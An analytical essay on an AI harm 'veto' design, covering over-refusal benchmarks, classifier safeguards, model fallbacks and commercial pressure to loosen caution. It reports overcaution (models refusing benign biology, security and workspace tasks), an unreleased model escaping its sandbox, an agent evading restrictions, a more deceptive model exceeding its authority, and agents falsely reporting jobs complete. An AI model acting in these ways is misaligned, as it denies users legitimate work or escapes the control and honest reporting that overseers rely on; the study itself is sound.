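Readers raised the default-action problem in the comments under Bengio's proposal. One objected that doing nothing can also cause harm, citing the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless somebody pulls a lever that diverts it towards one. An AI with the veto could never pull the lever. The commenter considered having the AI compare the world with and without its intervention, but noticed that uncertainty would still bias it towards inaction.

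Another commenter answered that this is acceptable at first. If a very powerful AI can't take charge of a burning aeroplane, people can choose not to put it in charge of one. A first generation of advanced systems could freeze in emergencies and still invent new technology, including a better and safer second generation. People tend to mind a disaster they caused much more than one they had nothing to do with. The commenter thought AI systems should probably share this tendency for a while, because an AI that tries to correct every injustice would be very hard to control.

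This is a good reply for a system that only does research. If it refuses to design a drug, patients are no worse off than if nobody had built the system. There are other researchers, and there is usually time to examine the hypothesis that caused the veto.

The reply works only if the system doesn't also freeze in the laboratory. Harm hypotheses tend to disagree most about novel actions, and research consists largely of those. This is a problem for the reply's own example, a second generation of more capable AI, which is about as novel as a project can get. Under some plausible hypotheses, building it does major harm. A system that is too cautious to land a plane may also be too cautious to design its successor. Perhaps it should be, but then the first generation can't be used to develop the second.

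The first commenter broadly accepted the reply but worried that if AI develops gradually, it may already be running many things by the time anybody relies on the veto. Freezing would then no longer be the same as leaving the world alone.

An AI might control an insulin pump overnight for a woman with type 1 diabetes. If the AI stops, her blood sugar rises, and within hours she may be dangerously ill. Before she had the AI, she set each night's dose herself. Stopping doesn't return her to that situation, because she is asleep and expects the AI to set tonight's dose.

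Comparison with a world that never had the AI therefore doesn't work once people depend on it. They dismiss the night nurse, let their own skills lapse and design other equipment around the system. The longer it works well, the more harm it can do by stopping. Advice against putting it in charge of a burning aeroplane is sound before anybody has installed it, but doesn't help decide what it should do if it is already flying the plane when the fire starts.

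The reply could still justify a restriction on deployment. Developers would use the veto only where stopping is harmless, such as in research tools that produce designs for people to check, and not in pumps or cockpits. This seems to be the reply's most defensible form, but it gives up on the veto as a general rule for AI agents. The restriction also works only if stopping remains harmless as people come to depend on the research tools. A hospital that relies on one to identify new infections is worse off if it stops during an outbreak.

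### Three possible defaults

Stopping is only one candidate. The system could also continue its current policy, or hand over to a person.

| Default | What it presupposes | How it can fail with the insulin pump |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | The process is safe without the system, or somebody else will take over in time | The woman gets no insulin |
| Continue the current policy | The policy was safe and the situation hasn't changed in a way that matters | Her sugar is falling, and the usual dose sends it lower |
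| Hand over to a person | Somebody is available, understands the problem and can act in time | She sleeps through the alarm |

Stopping suits a system whose work can wait, provided it can stop safely. A system that checks one step at a time can easily pass its last safe stopping point. The veto might permit a plane to take off and then, as new evidence arrives, block every landing, which is worse than never taking off. To avoid this, the system could start a plan only if stopping at each later stage is harmless under every plausible hypothesis. This rule blocks more plans and can still fail, because a hypothesis too implausible to count at take-off can become plausible during the flight.

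When the veto blocks every option, continuing the current policy avoids an abrupt change. An insulin pump that keeps to a steady background dose may do much better than one that shuts off. But the veto often blocks everything because something unfamiliar has happened, which is also a reason to doubt that the current policy is still safe. A default of continuing can also prolong harm. If the system detects signs that its usual dose may be slowly damaging the patient's kidneys, that dose is still the only action the veto can't block.

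Handing the decision to a person is often a good compromise when there is time. The veto doesn't bind her, so she can choose the lesser risk or decide that a far-fetched hypothesis doesn't matter. The system may also learn from her decision. But she needs the relevant information and enough practice to use it. A pilot who hasn't flown by hand for a year, for example, may be a poor choice to take over when an engine catches fire.

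The pump's owner also needs to get few enough questions that she can think about each one. If a hundred independent hypotheses each block 2% of actions, together they block nearly 87% of the actions the system considers. If the pump woke her that often, she would soon switch off the alarm, and handing decisions to her would then amount to doing nothing.

Handing control to a person also takes time, and the system must either stop or continue in the meantime, so a handover can't be the whole default for anything urgent. For the pump, a sensible combination might be an alarm to wake the woman and a low background dose, fixed in advance by a doctor. One plausible hypothesis is that her blood sugar is already so low that even this dose is harmful, and another is that it is so high that the dose is far too small. The doctor has to decide beforehand that neither hypothesis may block the dose for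 the few minutes until she wakes.

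## Over-refusal in language models with several safety filters

Today's commercial language models don't keep an explicit set of harm hypotheses, so researchers can't use them to measure directly how often the veto would block harmless actions. But many run behind several safety filters, and a system that refuses whenever any one filter flags a problem has the same structure as the single-hypothesis veto. Each filter corresponds to a harm hypothesis, refusal is the default action, and refusing an acceptable request is a false veto, called *over-refusal*.

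Published over-refusal rates may be lower than the rate of false vetoes under a rule that lets any plausible harm hypothesis block an action. Developers track how many requests their filters block and loosen them when the number gets too high, but nothing in the rule keeps false vetoes rare. A model may also refuse because of its own training, even when no filter blocks the request, and outside testers usually can't tell which part of the system refused.

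### How the errors of several filters add up

Suppose a chatbot has ten filters, and each wrongly blocks 0.5% of acceptable requests. If their errors are independent, a request gets past all ten with probability 0.995¹⁰, or 95.1%. Together the filters wrongly block

1 − 0.995¹⁰ = 4.9%.

As with harm hypotheses, the total over-refusal rate is lower when the filters' errors overlap. If half of each filter's errors fall on requests that all ten block, such as a chemistry teacher's questions about explosives, and the other half are independent, the total rate is about 2.7%.

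To keep the combined false-refusal rate of ten filters with independent errors at 0.5%, designers have to hold each filter to about 0.05%. They can make each filter less sensitive, so that it misses more harmful requests, or pay for more accurate filters. The problem is worse for agents, as it was for long plans under the veto, because every step has to pass every filter. If each of the ten filters has a false-refusal rate of 0.5%, a task of twenty independent steps has a 63% chance of at least one false veto.

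### Test prompts and real traffic

The usual way to measure over-refusal comes from *XSTest* (2023), a set of safe prompts that superficially resemble unsafe ones. One early model, Llama 2.0, would not answer "how to blow up a balloon" because it classed the question as "not meaningful". *XSTest* attributes such refusals to oversensitivity to particular words. *OR-Bench* (2024) automated prompt writing. It counts a refusal as over-refusal if a safe and plausible answer exists, as when a shopkeeper asks which shoplifting methods to look out for. *XSTest* has 250 safe prompts and *OR-Bench* has 80,000, according to *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026).

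The other method is to count refusals in real traffic. This gives much lower rates, because test prompts are close to the line between acceptable and harmful, and most real requests aren't. Suppose one request in 500 looks harmful but isn't, and a system refuses 40% of those and no other acceptable request. The over-refusal rate would be 40% on a benchmark made of such prompts, but only 0.08% of all traffic would be wrongly refused. A user who only asks for recipes may never notice the filters, but a security analyst who asks harmful-looking questions all day will have 40% of them refused.

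Real traffic is also unlabeled. Some of the refused requests were harmful, so the share of requests that a filter refuses is an upper limit on the share it refuses wrongly.

Newer models mostly do well on the original XSTest. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an audit of safety benchmarks for AI agents, reports XSTest results for a panel of models. The older Claude 3 Haiku refused 60% of the safe prompts and o3-mini refused 30%, but no other model refused more than 15%. Every model refused at least 83% of the unsafe prompts.

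OR-Bench tested 32 models and found that the safer ones tended to over-refuse more. The audit, however, found no link between over-refusal and scores on AgentHarm, a test of whether agents carry out harmful tasks. That comparison covered only 17 models, so it could have missed a moderate link.

### Biology and cybersecurity

Specialists fare much worse than the XSTest results suggest. Weidener and colleagues wrote 47 sets of three protein-design tasks, keeping the type of task the same within each set and changing the target. In one set, the model had to design a protein that binds to a human receptor, to a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium, or to a bacterial toxin. They call the first kind of target benign, the second borderline and the third dual-use, meaning that the work could serve good or bad ends. A separate test used 15 plainly harmful prompts that any well-behaved model should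 refuse. Each of 19 models received every prompt five times. These are some of the refusal rates:

| Model | Benign | Dual-use | Plainly harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8% | 17.0% | 96% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 100% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.4% | 0.9% | 1.3% |

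Grok 4.20 refused every plainly harmful prompt and hardly any benign ones, so a model can refuse harmful requests without refusing most biology questions. Claude Opus 4.6 already refused all the dual-use and plainly harmful prompts. Opus 4.7 could not improve on that, but it refused more than twice as many benign ones. The extra caution may have made Opus 4.7 harder to fool with disguised requests, but this test doesn't measure that.

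Weidener and colleagues treat refusing a dual-use prompt as the right response. That is debatable, because those prompts describe legitimate research. For example, a protein that binds to a toxin might be the start of an antidote. Some of the refusals in the 100% figure may therefore be false vetoes too. The results also reflect each company's whole service rather than the model alone. Nearly all the refusals by Anthropic's models gave the same reason, which suggests a fixed filter more than case-by-case judgment by the model.

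In an automated pipeline, one refusal can waste all the other steps because, as Weidener and colleagues point out, it ends the run instead of just making the result worse. Even at Gemini's refusal rate of 3.8% per step, a ten-step pipeline would finish only 68% of the time if the refusals were independent.

In *BioFirewall* (2026), some newer models had to screen genetic sequences for hazards. Claude Sonnet 5 declined to engage with 83% of the toxin sequences and 38% of the benign ones. Claude Opus 4.8 declined slightly fewer of the toxins (76%) but less than a fifth as many of the benign sequences (7%). Refusing a toxin is hardly a success here, though, since the task was to say whether the sequence was dangerous.

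Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, found a similar problem in cybersecurity. They analysed 2,390 requests that students had made while defending live computer systems in a US college competition. All the requests were legitimate, but the models refused 12.2% of them. The rate depended heavily on the task:

| Task | Refused |
|---|---|
| Making systems harder to attack | 43.8% |
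| Analysing malware | 34.3% |
| Assessing vulnerabilities | 22.7% |
| Responding to incidents | 18.9% |
| Reading logs | 0% |

The models date from 2024, and Campbell and colleagues counted vague, unhelpful answers as refusals, so the figures are a poor guide to how often a 2026 model refuses outright. Still, one would expect this pattern when defenders and attackers use the same vocabulary. The models also refused 21.8% of requests in which students said they were authorised, compared with 11.6% of other requests. The tasks themselves explain only a small part of this gap, since the rate fell to 13.7% when the researchers rewrote refused requests without the statement. Attackers can also claim to be authorised, so a model may learn to treat the claim as suspicious.

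### Agents that use tools

A person can rephrase a question after a refusal. Campbell and colleagues warn that an autonomous agent may instead fail silently and report the job as complete, leaving a system exposed.

Researchers have only recently begun to measure over-refusal in agents directly. *AgentBoundary* (2026) describes itself as the first benchmark designed to do so. It groups tasks in fours, with the same tools and workflow but different facts about what the agent has permission to do. If an agent completes the authorised version, its refusal of another task in the group is more likely to be a decision than a lack of skill. *BLINDSPOT* (2026) covers longer tasks and uses a language model to judge whether a refusal was justified when fixed rules about policy and authorisation can't settle the question.

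One refusal can also lead to another. In *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026), researchers placed examples of earlier refusals in the histories of open models, then gave them ordinary tasks:

| Model | No earlier refusals | One | Five | Twenty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 0.9% | 9.2% | 14.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.6% | 1.1% | 9.2% | 12.8% |
| Qwen3 30B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.8% |
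| Gemma 4 4B | 15.7% | 18.1% | 20.4% | 20.8% |

For the Llama models, errors at different steps are not independent. A false veto early in a task raises the chance of another one later, even if the two steps are unrelated. Qwen3 30B was barely affected, so language-model agents don't necessarily have this problem.

While preparing *1GC-7RC* (2026), a benchmark of research tasks, its developers found that Claude Opus 4.7 occasionally mistook its own workspace files for untrusted code that needed a malware audit. It then refused to edit them and made no progress. The developers added a note to every agent's instructions explaining whose files they were.

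### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published figures on the protection its filters provide and on their drawbacks. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained language models as classifiers to spot requests and answers that could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The training examples came from a written list of permitted and forbidden content, called a constitution. One classifier reads the user's input and another reads the model's output as it appears. Either can stop the exchange on its own.

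Adding filters increases protection. In a sample of attacks by paid testers, about 14% succeeded when the model had only its own safety training. Adding an input classifier reduced this to 2%, and adding an output classifier as well reduced it to 0.5%.

The first version refused about 44% of traffic on Anthropic's chat service, which was far too much for ordinary use. Sharma and colleagues then described harmless content in much more detail, varied the training examples in more ways, and reset the thresholds. The improved version covered the same subject matter but refused only about 1.7% of traffic, and it stopped more of the sampled attacks. The testers had aimed those attacks at the first version, so the comparison may overstate the improvement. Still, most of the first version's mistaken refusals seem to have come from poor classifiers, and better ones removed them without an obvious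 loss of protection.

A version that covered only chemical weapons did even better. It raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations, or about 19 conversations, and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. In automated tests, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 86% to under 5%. The added refusals were more noticeable among chemistry questions.

Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic first fixed how many false vetoes they would accept, then chose the classifier thresholds that caught the most attacks within those limits. On OR-Bench, for example, the classifiers could add at most five percentage points to the refusal rate. With the Bayesian guardrail, designers instead fix the acceptable chance of losing the true hypothesis and accept however many false vetoes result. Anthropic's method keeps the product usable, but no theorem limits the harm it lets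 through.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, compared four later systems. The computing cost in this table is relative to the first system, and a serious vulnerability is an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of the testers' target questions:

| System | Computing cost | Serious vulnerabilities per million test queries | Share of real traffic refused |
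|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads the whole exchange | 150% | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then an expensive one | 27.8% | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Production system | 3.5% | 5.1 | 0.050% |

Cunningham and colleagues compare the production system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025. The 0.073% in their own table seems a fairer baseline, because the 2025 figure comes from another system and counts conversations, which can contain several queries. Measured from 0.073%, the refusal rate fell by about a third, though it is slightly higher than in the two intermediate systems.

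The production system clearly uses less computation, but its gain in protection is less certain than it looks in the table. Testers found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 queries to the production system and five in 569,000 queries to the previous system. If the two systems were equally secure, testers would still have had nearly an even chance of finding at most one vulnerability in the production system.

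The production system no longer lets a single filter block an exchange. Its first stage, a check on the model's internal activity that takes very little compute, flags about 5.5% of traffic. If every flag led to a refusal, the system would refuse about 110 times as many queries as it does. Instead, a flag sends the exchange to a second classifier, and the decision depends on a weighted average of the two scores. At least on attacks, the errors of these two stages are more independent than those of two ordinary classifiers. Independent errors partly cancel in an average, whereas they would add to the false refusals if either stage could block an exchange alone.

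This doesn't show that averaging would work as well for harm hypotheses. Both of Anthropic's classifiers estimate whether an exchange breaks the same written rules, but the injury and consent hypotheses define harm differently. If the consent hypothesis is right, averaging in the injury hypothesis's result makes the answer worse. The first stage can also still let a harmful exchange through, because the second classifier only checks exchanges that the first one flags.

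### Handing the request to a weaker model

When a safety filter flags a question, the system doesn't have to refuse it. Anthropic blocked almost all biology questions when it launched Claude Fable 5, a model that can outperform experts on some complex biological tasks. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the release by weeks or months. The company expected to block many harmless questions, so it arranged for a less capable Claude model to answer the blocked ones.

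By August 2026, Anthropic had rewritten the constitution for this filter and retrained it. In the company's own tests, about 85% fewer biology questions went to the weaker model. People should now be switched to that model far less often when they ask about lab results, symptoms or schoolwork, which suggests that the original filter often caught such questions. Anthropic doesn't give the rates before and after, so we can't tell how many false vetoes remain. The filter also still deliberately catches some requests that are very likely harmless, as a safety margin.

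Professional biologists gain much less. Fable 5 isn't yet much use for work in virology, toxicology or molecular design, which still triggers the filter. Anthropic uses captopril to show why harmful and legitimate research are hard to separate. Scientists developed this blood-pressure drug by isolating toxic components of snake venom.

A weaker answer can be far better than none. If Fable 5's answer would be worth 10 to a medical student and a weaker model's answer 8, a false veto that falls back to the weaker model loses the student 2 instead of 10. The fallback also reduces the danger, because the harm Anthropic fears depends on how capable the model is. It wouldn't help with the insulin pump, since a wrong dose is just as dangerous from a weak model as from a strong one.

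The fallback to a weaker model also has drawbacks. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* tells users to expect a high rate of switching in cybersecurity, although the model can assist with routine security work. The filters check files and search results as well as the user's messages, so text that the user never wrote can trigger a switch. The weaker model then stays in place until the user switches back, at which point the original message may trigger the filter again. The weaker model has filters too, and they may also block the request.

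Customers who connect their own software to Fable 5 get a refusal unless they have set up the fallback. The fallback has disrupted outside testing. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, evaluators who used Anthropic's coding tool had to search the logs to find out which model had answered. A test that counts only refusals would miss these false vetoes, because the fallback model still answers the question.

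Anthropic applies different filters to different models and subjects. Its *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* lists biology filters for Opus 5.5 similar to Fable 5's, but none that switch models for the less capable Opus 5. In cybersecurity, both Opus models can scan source code for flaws, but they may pass requests to another model if they involve penetration testing, in which a company has someone attack its own systems to find weaknesses. Attempts to extract a model's internal reasoning are not passed to another model.

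When OpenAI's filters flag a cybersecurity or biology request to certain GPT-5.6 models, a further automated check runs while the user waits. The user can retry with a faster, less capable model, and if the check fails, the answer doesn't appear. OpenAI says that after many flagged requests, the checks may temporarily run on everything the account sends to those models, including requests unrelated to either subject. False flags on a researcher's biology questions can therefore also delay her other work.

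### Wider access for vetted users

Many filters block a request because the person making it might be an attacker. Evidence about who that person is can settle whether they are, without any change to the request. A student's typed claim that she is authorised is weak evidence, since an attacker could type the same thing, but a verified identity is much harder to fake.

OpenAI's access programme, Daybreak, works on this principle. Its Blue tier reduces refusals for verified defensive work, including malware analysis and incident response, two of the tasks that models often refused in the student competition. The Red tier adds penetration testing and specialised cybersecurity models. Anthropic has one programme for cybersecurity and another for life-science organisations.

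Vetting takes effort and excludes some users. An individual who applies for Daybreak Blue needs a paid plan, an identity check and a physical security key, and may still be turned down. Only approved organisations can apply for Red. Neither tier covers products a company offers to its customers, so a security firm could use the wider access internally but couldn't build it into a service for a hospital.

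The newest models are often the last to get wider access. With Blue approval, GPT-6 Sol refuses less, but GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra keep their standard safeguards. Anthropic's cybersecurity programme likewise includes Opus 5 but not Opus 5.5. A verified defender may therefore have to choose between the most capable model and one that refuses fewer of her requests.

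## Competition and the pressure to drop costly hypotheses

A customer whose model refuses too much of her work can switch to another developer's model. If enough customers switch, the original developer has a commercial reason to remove the harm hypotheses that block the most actions, whether or not those hypotheses are wrong. The veto could then fail in practice even if the argument for it is sound.

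### The conservatism knob

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, raised this problem in the comments under Bengio's proposal. He thought it acceptable for an early AI to be unable to take charge of a burning aeroplane. In his view, an AI that does nothing isn't dangerous in itself, but its programmers would probably turn down the "conservatism" knob bit by bit until it did something useful. By then, nobody could be sure that the remaining caution was enough.

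Byrnes imagines the programmers admitting that they have no perfect proof, but reassuring themselves that all the *likely* hypotheses predict no major harm. Bengio's argument requires that all the *plausible* hypotheses predict no major harm, and there are usually more of these. In the Bayesian guardrail, programmers would switch from plausible to likely hypotheses by raising the plausibility threshold α.

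Competition puts pressure on companies to raise α. Suppose two companies sell equally capable AI systems, and only one of them uses the veto. Its system completes fewer tasks, because some of its vetoes block harmless actions. Customers can't see the accidents that the other vetoes prevented, so they judge the system mostly by its unfinished tasks. Some of them move to the rival, and so do some software developers who build products on these systems. The cautious company loses money that it needs for staff and computing power. Eventually it raises α until its system is about as useful as the other one. If the rival then loosens its own safeguards to regain its lead, the process starts again.

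Bengio expected economic and military pressures to keep driving AI capabilities forward, even if nobody had worked out how to make very capable systems safe. In the 2026 interview with Wiblin, he said his own design need not cost more than current systems and might be more capable as well as more honest. Critics reply that the leading models are advancing so fast, and cost so much to match, that his design may arrive too late to matter. Even if Bengio is right about the cost of building the system, it could still often decline to act, which customers also care about.

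The argument applies more to some markets than to others. A hospital that is liable for its mistakes may pay extra for caution, and a customer whose tasks are never contested loses nothing by choosing the cautious system. A company can also respond to complaints by making its vetoes more accurate, as Anthropic did when it retrained classifiers that had refused far too many ordinary requests. The concern is with cases where loosening the threshold is easier than improving accuracy.

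### Two reasons for removing a hypothesis

A developer can prune a hypothesis because evidence counts against it, or because it blocks many actions. Suppose a system has ten equally probable hypotheses, one of which is true. Under each of nine lenient hypotheses, 1% of actions are harmful, while under the remaining strict one, 30% are. If their vetoes are independent, the system permits 0.99⁹ × 0.7, or about 64%, of actions.

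| Change to the set | Actions permitted | Chance that the set contains the true hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.9% | 100% |
| Drop a lenient hypothesis without evidence | 64.6% | 90% |
| Drop the strict hypothesis without evidence | 91.4% | 90% |
| Drop the strict hypothesis after evidence of 1,000 to 1 against it | 91.4% | 99.99% |

Dropping any one hypothesis without evidence reduces protection by the same ten percentage points. A developer who wants a more useful system will therefore drop the strict hypothesis and keep the lenient ones, because dropping the strict one raises the share of permitted actions by 27 points, while dropping a lenient one would raise it by less than one.

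The strict hypothesis is also the most dangerous one to drop. If it is true, 30% of the actions that the system then permits are harmful, compared with 1% if the developer had dropped a lenient hypothesis and that one had been true. Dropping the strict hypothesis allows about 274 more of every 1,000 candidate actions. There is a 90% chance that all of these additional actions are harmless and a 10% chance that all of them are harmful.

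The gain is obvious to customers. The chance that the system can finish a job that takes five such actions rises from 11% to 64%. The deletion also has a 90% chance of never hurting anybody, in which case the strict hypothesis will look like a nuisance to everyone, and the next deletion would be easier to justify. With twenty equally probable hypotheses, dropping one removes only 5% of the protection, which may look acceptable. After ten such decisions, the chance that the true hypothesis is still in the set is 50%.

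When the evidence is 1,000 to 1 against the strict hypothesis, it is reasonable for many purposes for a developer to drop it. The system then keeps the same nine hypotheses and permits the same actions as it would if the developer had dropped it for purely commercial reasons. An outsider who sees only the final set can't tell whether the developer acted on the evidence or on commercial pressure.

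Byrnes would rather have the AI gather information to reduce its uncertainty and stay highly conservative about whatever remains. This would make the system more useful over time without giving up protection. But it doesn't help with hypotheses that no data can eliminate. Gathering information also takes time, and a less cautious rival can sell its product in the meantime.

### Pruning without a deletion

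A strict hypothesis can also disappear without anyone deciding to delete it. If the neural network that generates the hypotheses never produces it, it cannot block any action.

Suppose a developer can run only five of the ten hypotheses and picks them at random, so that half of the possible sets include the strict one. The developer builds four sets this way, tests them on ordinary tasks and releases the most useful. Sets without the strict hypothesis permit about 95% of actions, and sets with it permit 67%, so the developer will release a set that contains it only if all four do, which has a one in sixteen chance. The released set is no less likely than any other five to contain the true hypothesis, but it nearly always omits the one under which the most actions are harmful, and the developer may never learn that this hypothesis existed.

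Training can have a similar effect. If developers reward the whole system for completing tasks, and the reward also adjusts the part that weighs hypotheses, training will reduce the weight of any hypothesis that interferes with those tasks. Suppose each round cuts the weight of the strict hypothesis by 26% and that of each lenient one by 1%. After twenty rounds, once the weights are rescaled to add up to 1, the strict hypothesis has fallen from 10% to about 0.03%. Evidence of 330 to 1 against it would have produced the same drop, but there was no such evidence. With α at 0.001, the strict hypothesis loses its veto even though nobody has changed α, and the developers may sincerely believe that they removed nothing.

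In principle, separate training would prevent this. The part that estimates harm would learn only from data about the world, without influence from the part that looks for useful actions. But developers would still choose between finished systems, and they would almost certainly know which ones their customers preferred.

### Drug alerts that doctors override

Hospital prescribing software offers some evidence about how people treat a cautious system with many false alarms. When a doctor enters a prescription, the software may check it for allergies, drug interactions and unsafe doses. One failed check triggers an alert, much as one hypothesis is enough for a veto, but the doctor can usually override the alert.

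*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of overridden alerts. Average override rates ranged from 46.2% to 96.2%. Reviewers, mostly pharmacists and physicians, used guidelines and patients' charts to decide whether the overrides were appropriate. The share they judged appropriate ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the study and the type of alert.

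An appropriate override roughly corresponds to a false veto that somebody has caught. In many of the studies most overrides were appropriate, so the doctors had good reason to be annoyed. But they did not reliably distinguish the alerts they could ignore from those they should have heeded. Nanji and colleagues, whose study is among the 23, found these rates in outpatient care:

| Type of alert | Overridden | Share of overrides that reviewers approved |
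|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 77.4% | 92% |
| Duplicate drug | 28.6% | 82% |
| Patient's age | 79.0% | 39% |
| Kidney function | 78.0% | 12% |
| Drug interaction | 60.2% | 12% |

Clinicians overrode kidney alerts about as often as allergy alerts, but reviewers approved nearly all of the allergy overrides and few of the kidney ones. If a hospital had switched off the alerts its staff overrode most, it would have removed the kidney alerts before the duplicate-drug alerts.

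A high approval rate for overrides can also be misleading. In a study by Straichman and colleagues, clinicians overrode 96.2% of alerts, and reviewers approved 84.5% of the overrides. At those rates, clinicians would wrongly override about 149 of every 1,000 alerts and accept only 38. Even if all 38 deserved attention, clinicians would still override about four-fifths of the alerts that did.

The figures depend heavily on who judges the overrides and which ones they examine. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* covers 24,849 drug-interaction alerts at primary care practices from 2009 to 2011, the same years as the study by Nanji and colleagues. Its reviewers approved 68.2% of the overrides they checked, compared with 12% in the table. The sample came from the 62 clinicians with the highest override rates, so it may not represent the rest. Of the 158 overrides the reviewers rejected, 34 raised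 patients' risk of serotonin syndrome, a dangerous drug reaction, and 26 raised their risk of heart damage.

Inappropriate overrides seem to harm patients. Only five of the 23 studies looked at adverse drug effects, but Poly and colleagues list an increase in all five.

The doctors' stated reasons include both kinds of pruning. "Patient has already tolerated this combination" is evidence against the alert. "No reasonable alternatives" means that obeying the alert would leave the patient without a good substitute. That may be a good reason to prescribe the drug, but it doesn't make the danger any less likely. "Will monitor", one of the most common reasons, is a promise to collect the evidence later.

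Nasuhara, Sakushima and colleagues (2015), in *Physicians' responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides*, likewise warn that having to deal with many alerts can lead clinicians to override important ones along with unimportant ones. This supports Byrnes's claim that people who face many false alarms will also discard some true ones, but it doesn't show that competition would make AI developers do the same. Deleting a hypothesis removes it for every user, whereas an overridden alert usually appears again for the next patient. But a developer has more time to examine a hypothesis than a doctor has to read an alert.

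### What two AI companies did in 2026

Commercial language models keep no explicit harm hypotheses, so the nearest comparison is developers' decisions about when to train and release the models. These decisions concern company policy rather than which harm hypotheses count as plausible, but they show how developers behave when caution becomes expensive.

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. It removed that commitment on 24 February 2026. *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) quotes the company's argument that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the developers with the weakest protections would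 set the pace. Firstpost reports that Anthropic also told Business Insider the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

Anthropic (2026) gave another reason besides competition, which was that its capability levels had turned out to be much more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and by the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available. The company says it applied the relevant safeguards in these doubtful cases anyway.

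Ambiguity of this kind is a poor reason for pruning, because under the veto a hypothesis that the evidence neither confirms nor refutes can still block an action. Mainly, the hypothesis had become more burdensome to act on, so the decision looks closer to pruning for that reason. But Anthropic's argument about the weakest developers is also about harm. If a pause by one careful company makes the world less safe, then pausing is a default action that may itself be harmful, like withholding the injection on the island.

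The Wall Street Journal attributed the change to competitive pressure. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critical commentary, finds that explanation oversimplified but not wrong. It also reports that many people who follow Anthropic closely believe the company broke its commitments.

OpenAI, by contrast, twice accepted delays for the sake of safety that summer and autumn. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reports that in August the company paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. On 20 September, an agent that was supposed to train offline got round its restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Monitoring raised the alarm after 15 minutes, and the training run stopped about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release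 over safety concerns*. OpenAI then halted training, evaluation and tool use with its most capable models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) dates the restart to 1 October, and The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* gives the length of the pause as 11 days.

OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because in internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes exceeded its authority without asking. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, saying "for anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off". The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* describes the decision as a rare case of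 a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds. The decision came the day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, when a new model would have been especially welcome.

Developers face a similar trade-off when they train a system to get blocked less often. Mint reports that OpenAI had made progress on "model laziness", a tendency to put in less effort when a task becomes difficult, but had to choose between a more persistent model and one that stayed within its authority. A model that stops to ask permission also completes fewer tasks on its own. This doesn't prove that training for persistence caused the unauthorised behaviour, but developers who reward completed work should watch for it.

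These decisions are evidence against the claim that companies always give in to competition, but they are weaker evidence that a company would keep a costly harm hypothesis for years. The September pause was short, and OpenAI had already released GPT-6 Astra. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had both called for slower AI development earlier that month, so OpenAI may have expected less pressure from its main rival. OpenAI was also responding to behaviour it had observed, whereas Anthropic's pledge concerned dangers that its tests could neither establish nor rule out. Many of the hypotheses that need a veto also can't be established or ruled out by tests.

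### Protecting hypotheses from their costs

Fixing α before deployment would stop a developer from raising it after every complaint, but α is only one of several settings that determine which hypotheses can block actions. If ten hypotheses each start with a weight of 10% and α is 0.01, all ten can block actions. If the developer instead gives a strict hypothesis a starting weight of 0.5%, it loses that ability before the system has seen any data, without any change to α. The developer would also have to fix the prior and the method of generating hypotheses beforehand.

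A developer that makes its own rules can also change them. Anthropic kept its pause commitment for about two and a half years, and the changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four further revisions between April and July 2026. Some revision is sensible because a threshold set in advance can be wrong. If the threshold makes the system useless, the developer will probably abandon the veto altogether.

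A more flexible safeguard would require developers to record their evidence against every hypothesis they drop. They would list the observations that count against it and how probable those observations were under it and under its rivals. The record should be the same whether the hypothesis blocked 1% of actions or 30%. A developer that wants to drop a hypothesis that no evidence could eliminate would have to say so and estimate how much protection the system loses. In the example of the ten hypotheses, the developer would record a loss of ten percentage points.

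Such records can become a formality. Some of the prescribing systems in the review by Poly and colleagues asked doctors for a reason but accepted "other" with no explanation. A record of deletions would also miss hypotheses that the network never generated or that training gradually weakened. Developers could catch those by keeping a list of known strict hypotheses and checking after each round of training whether their weights had changed more than the evidence justified.

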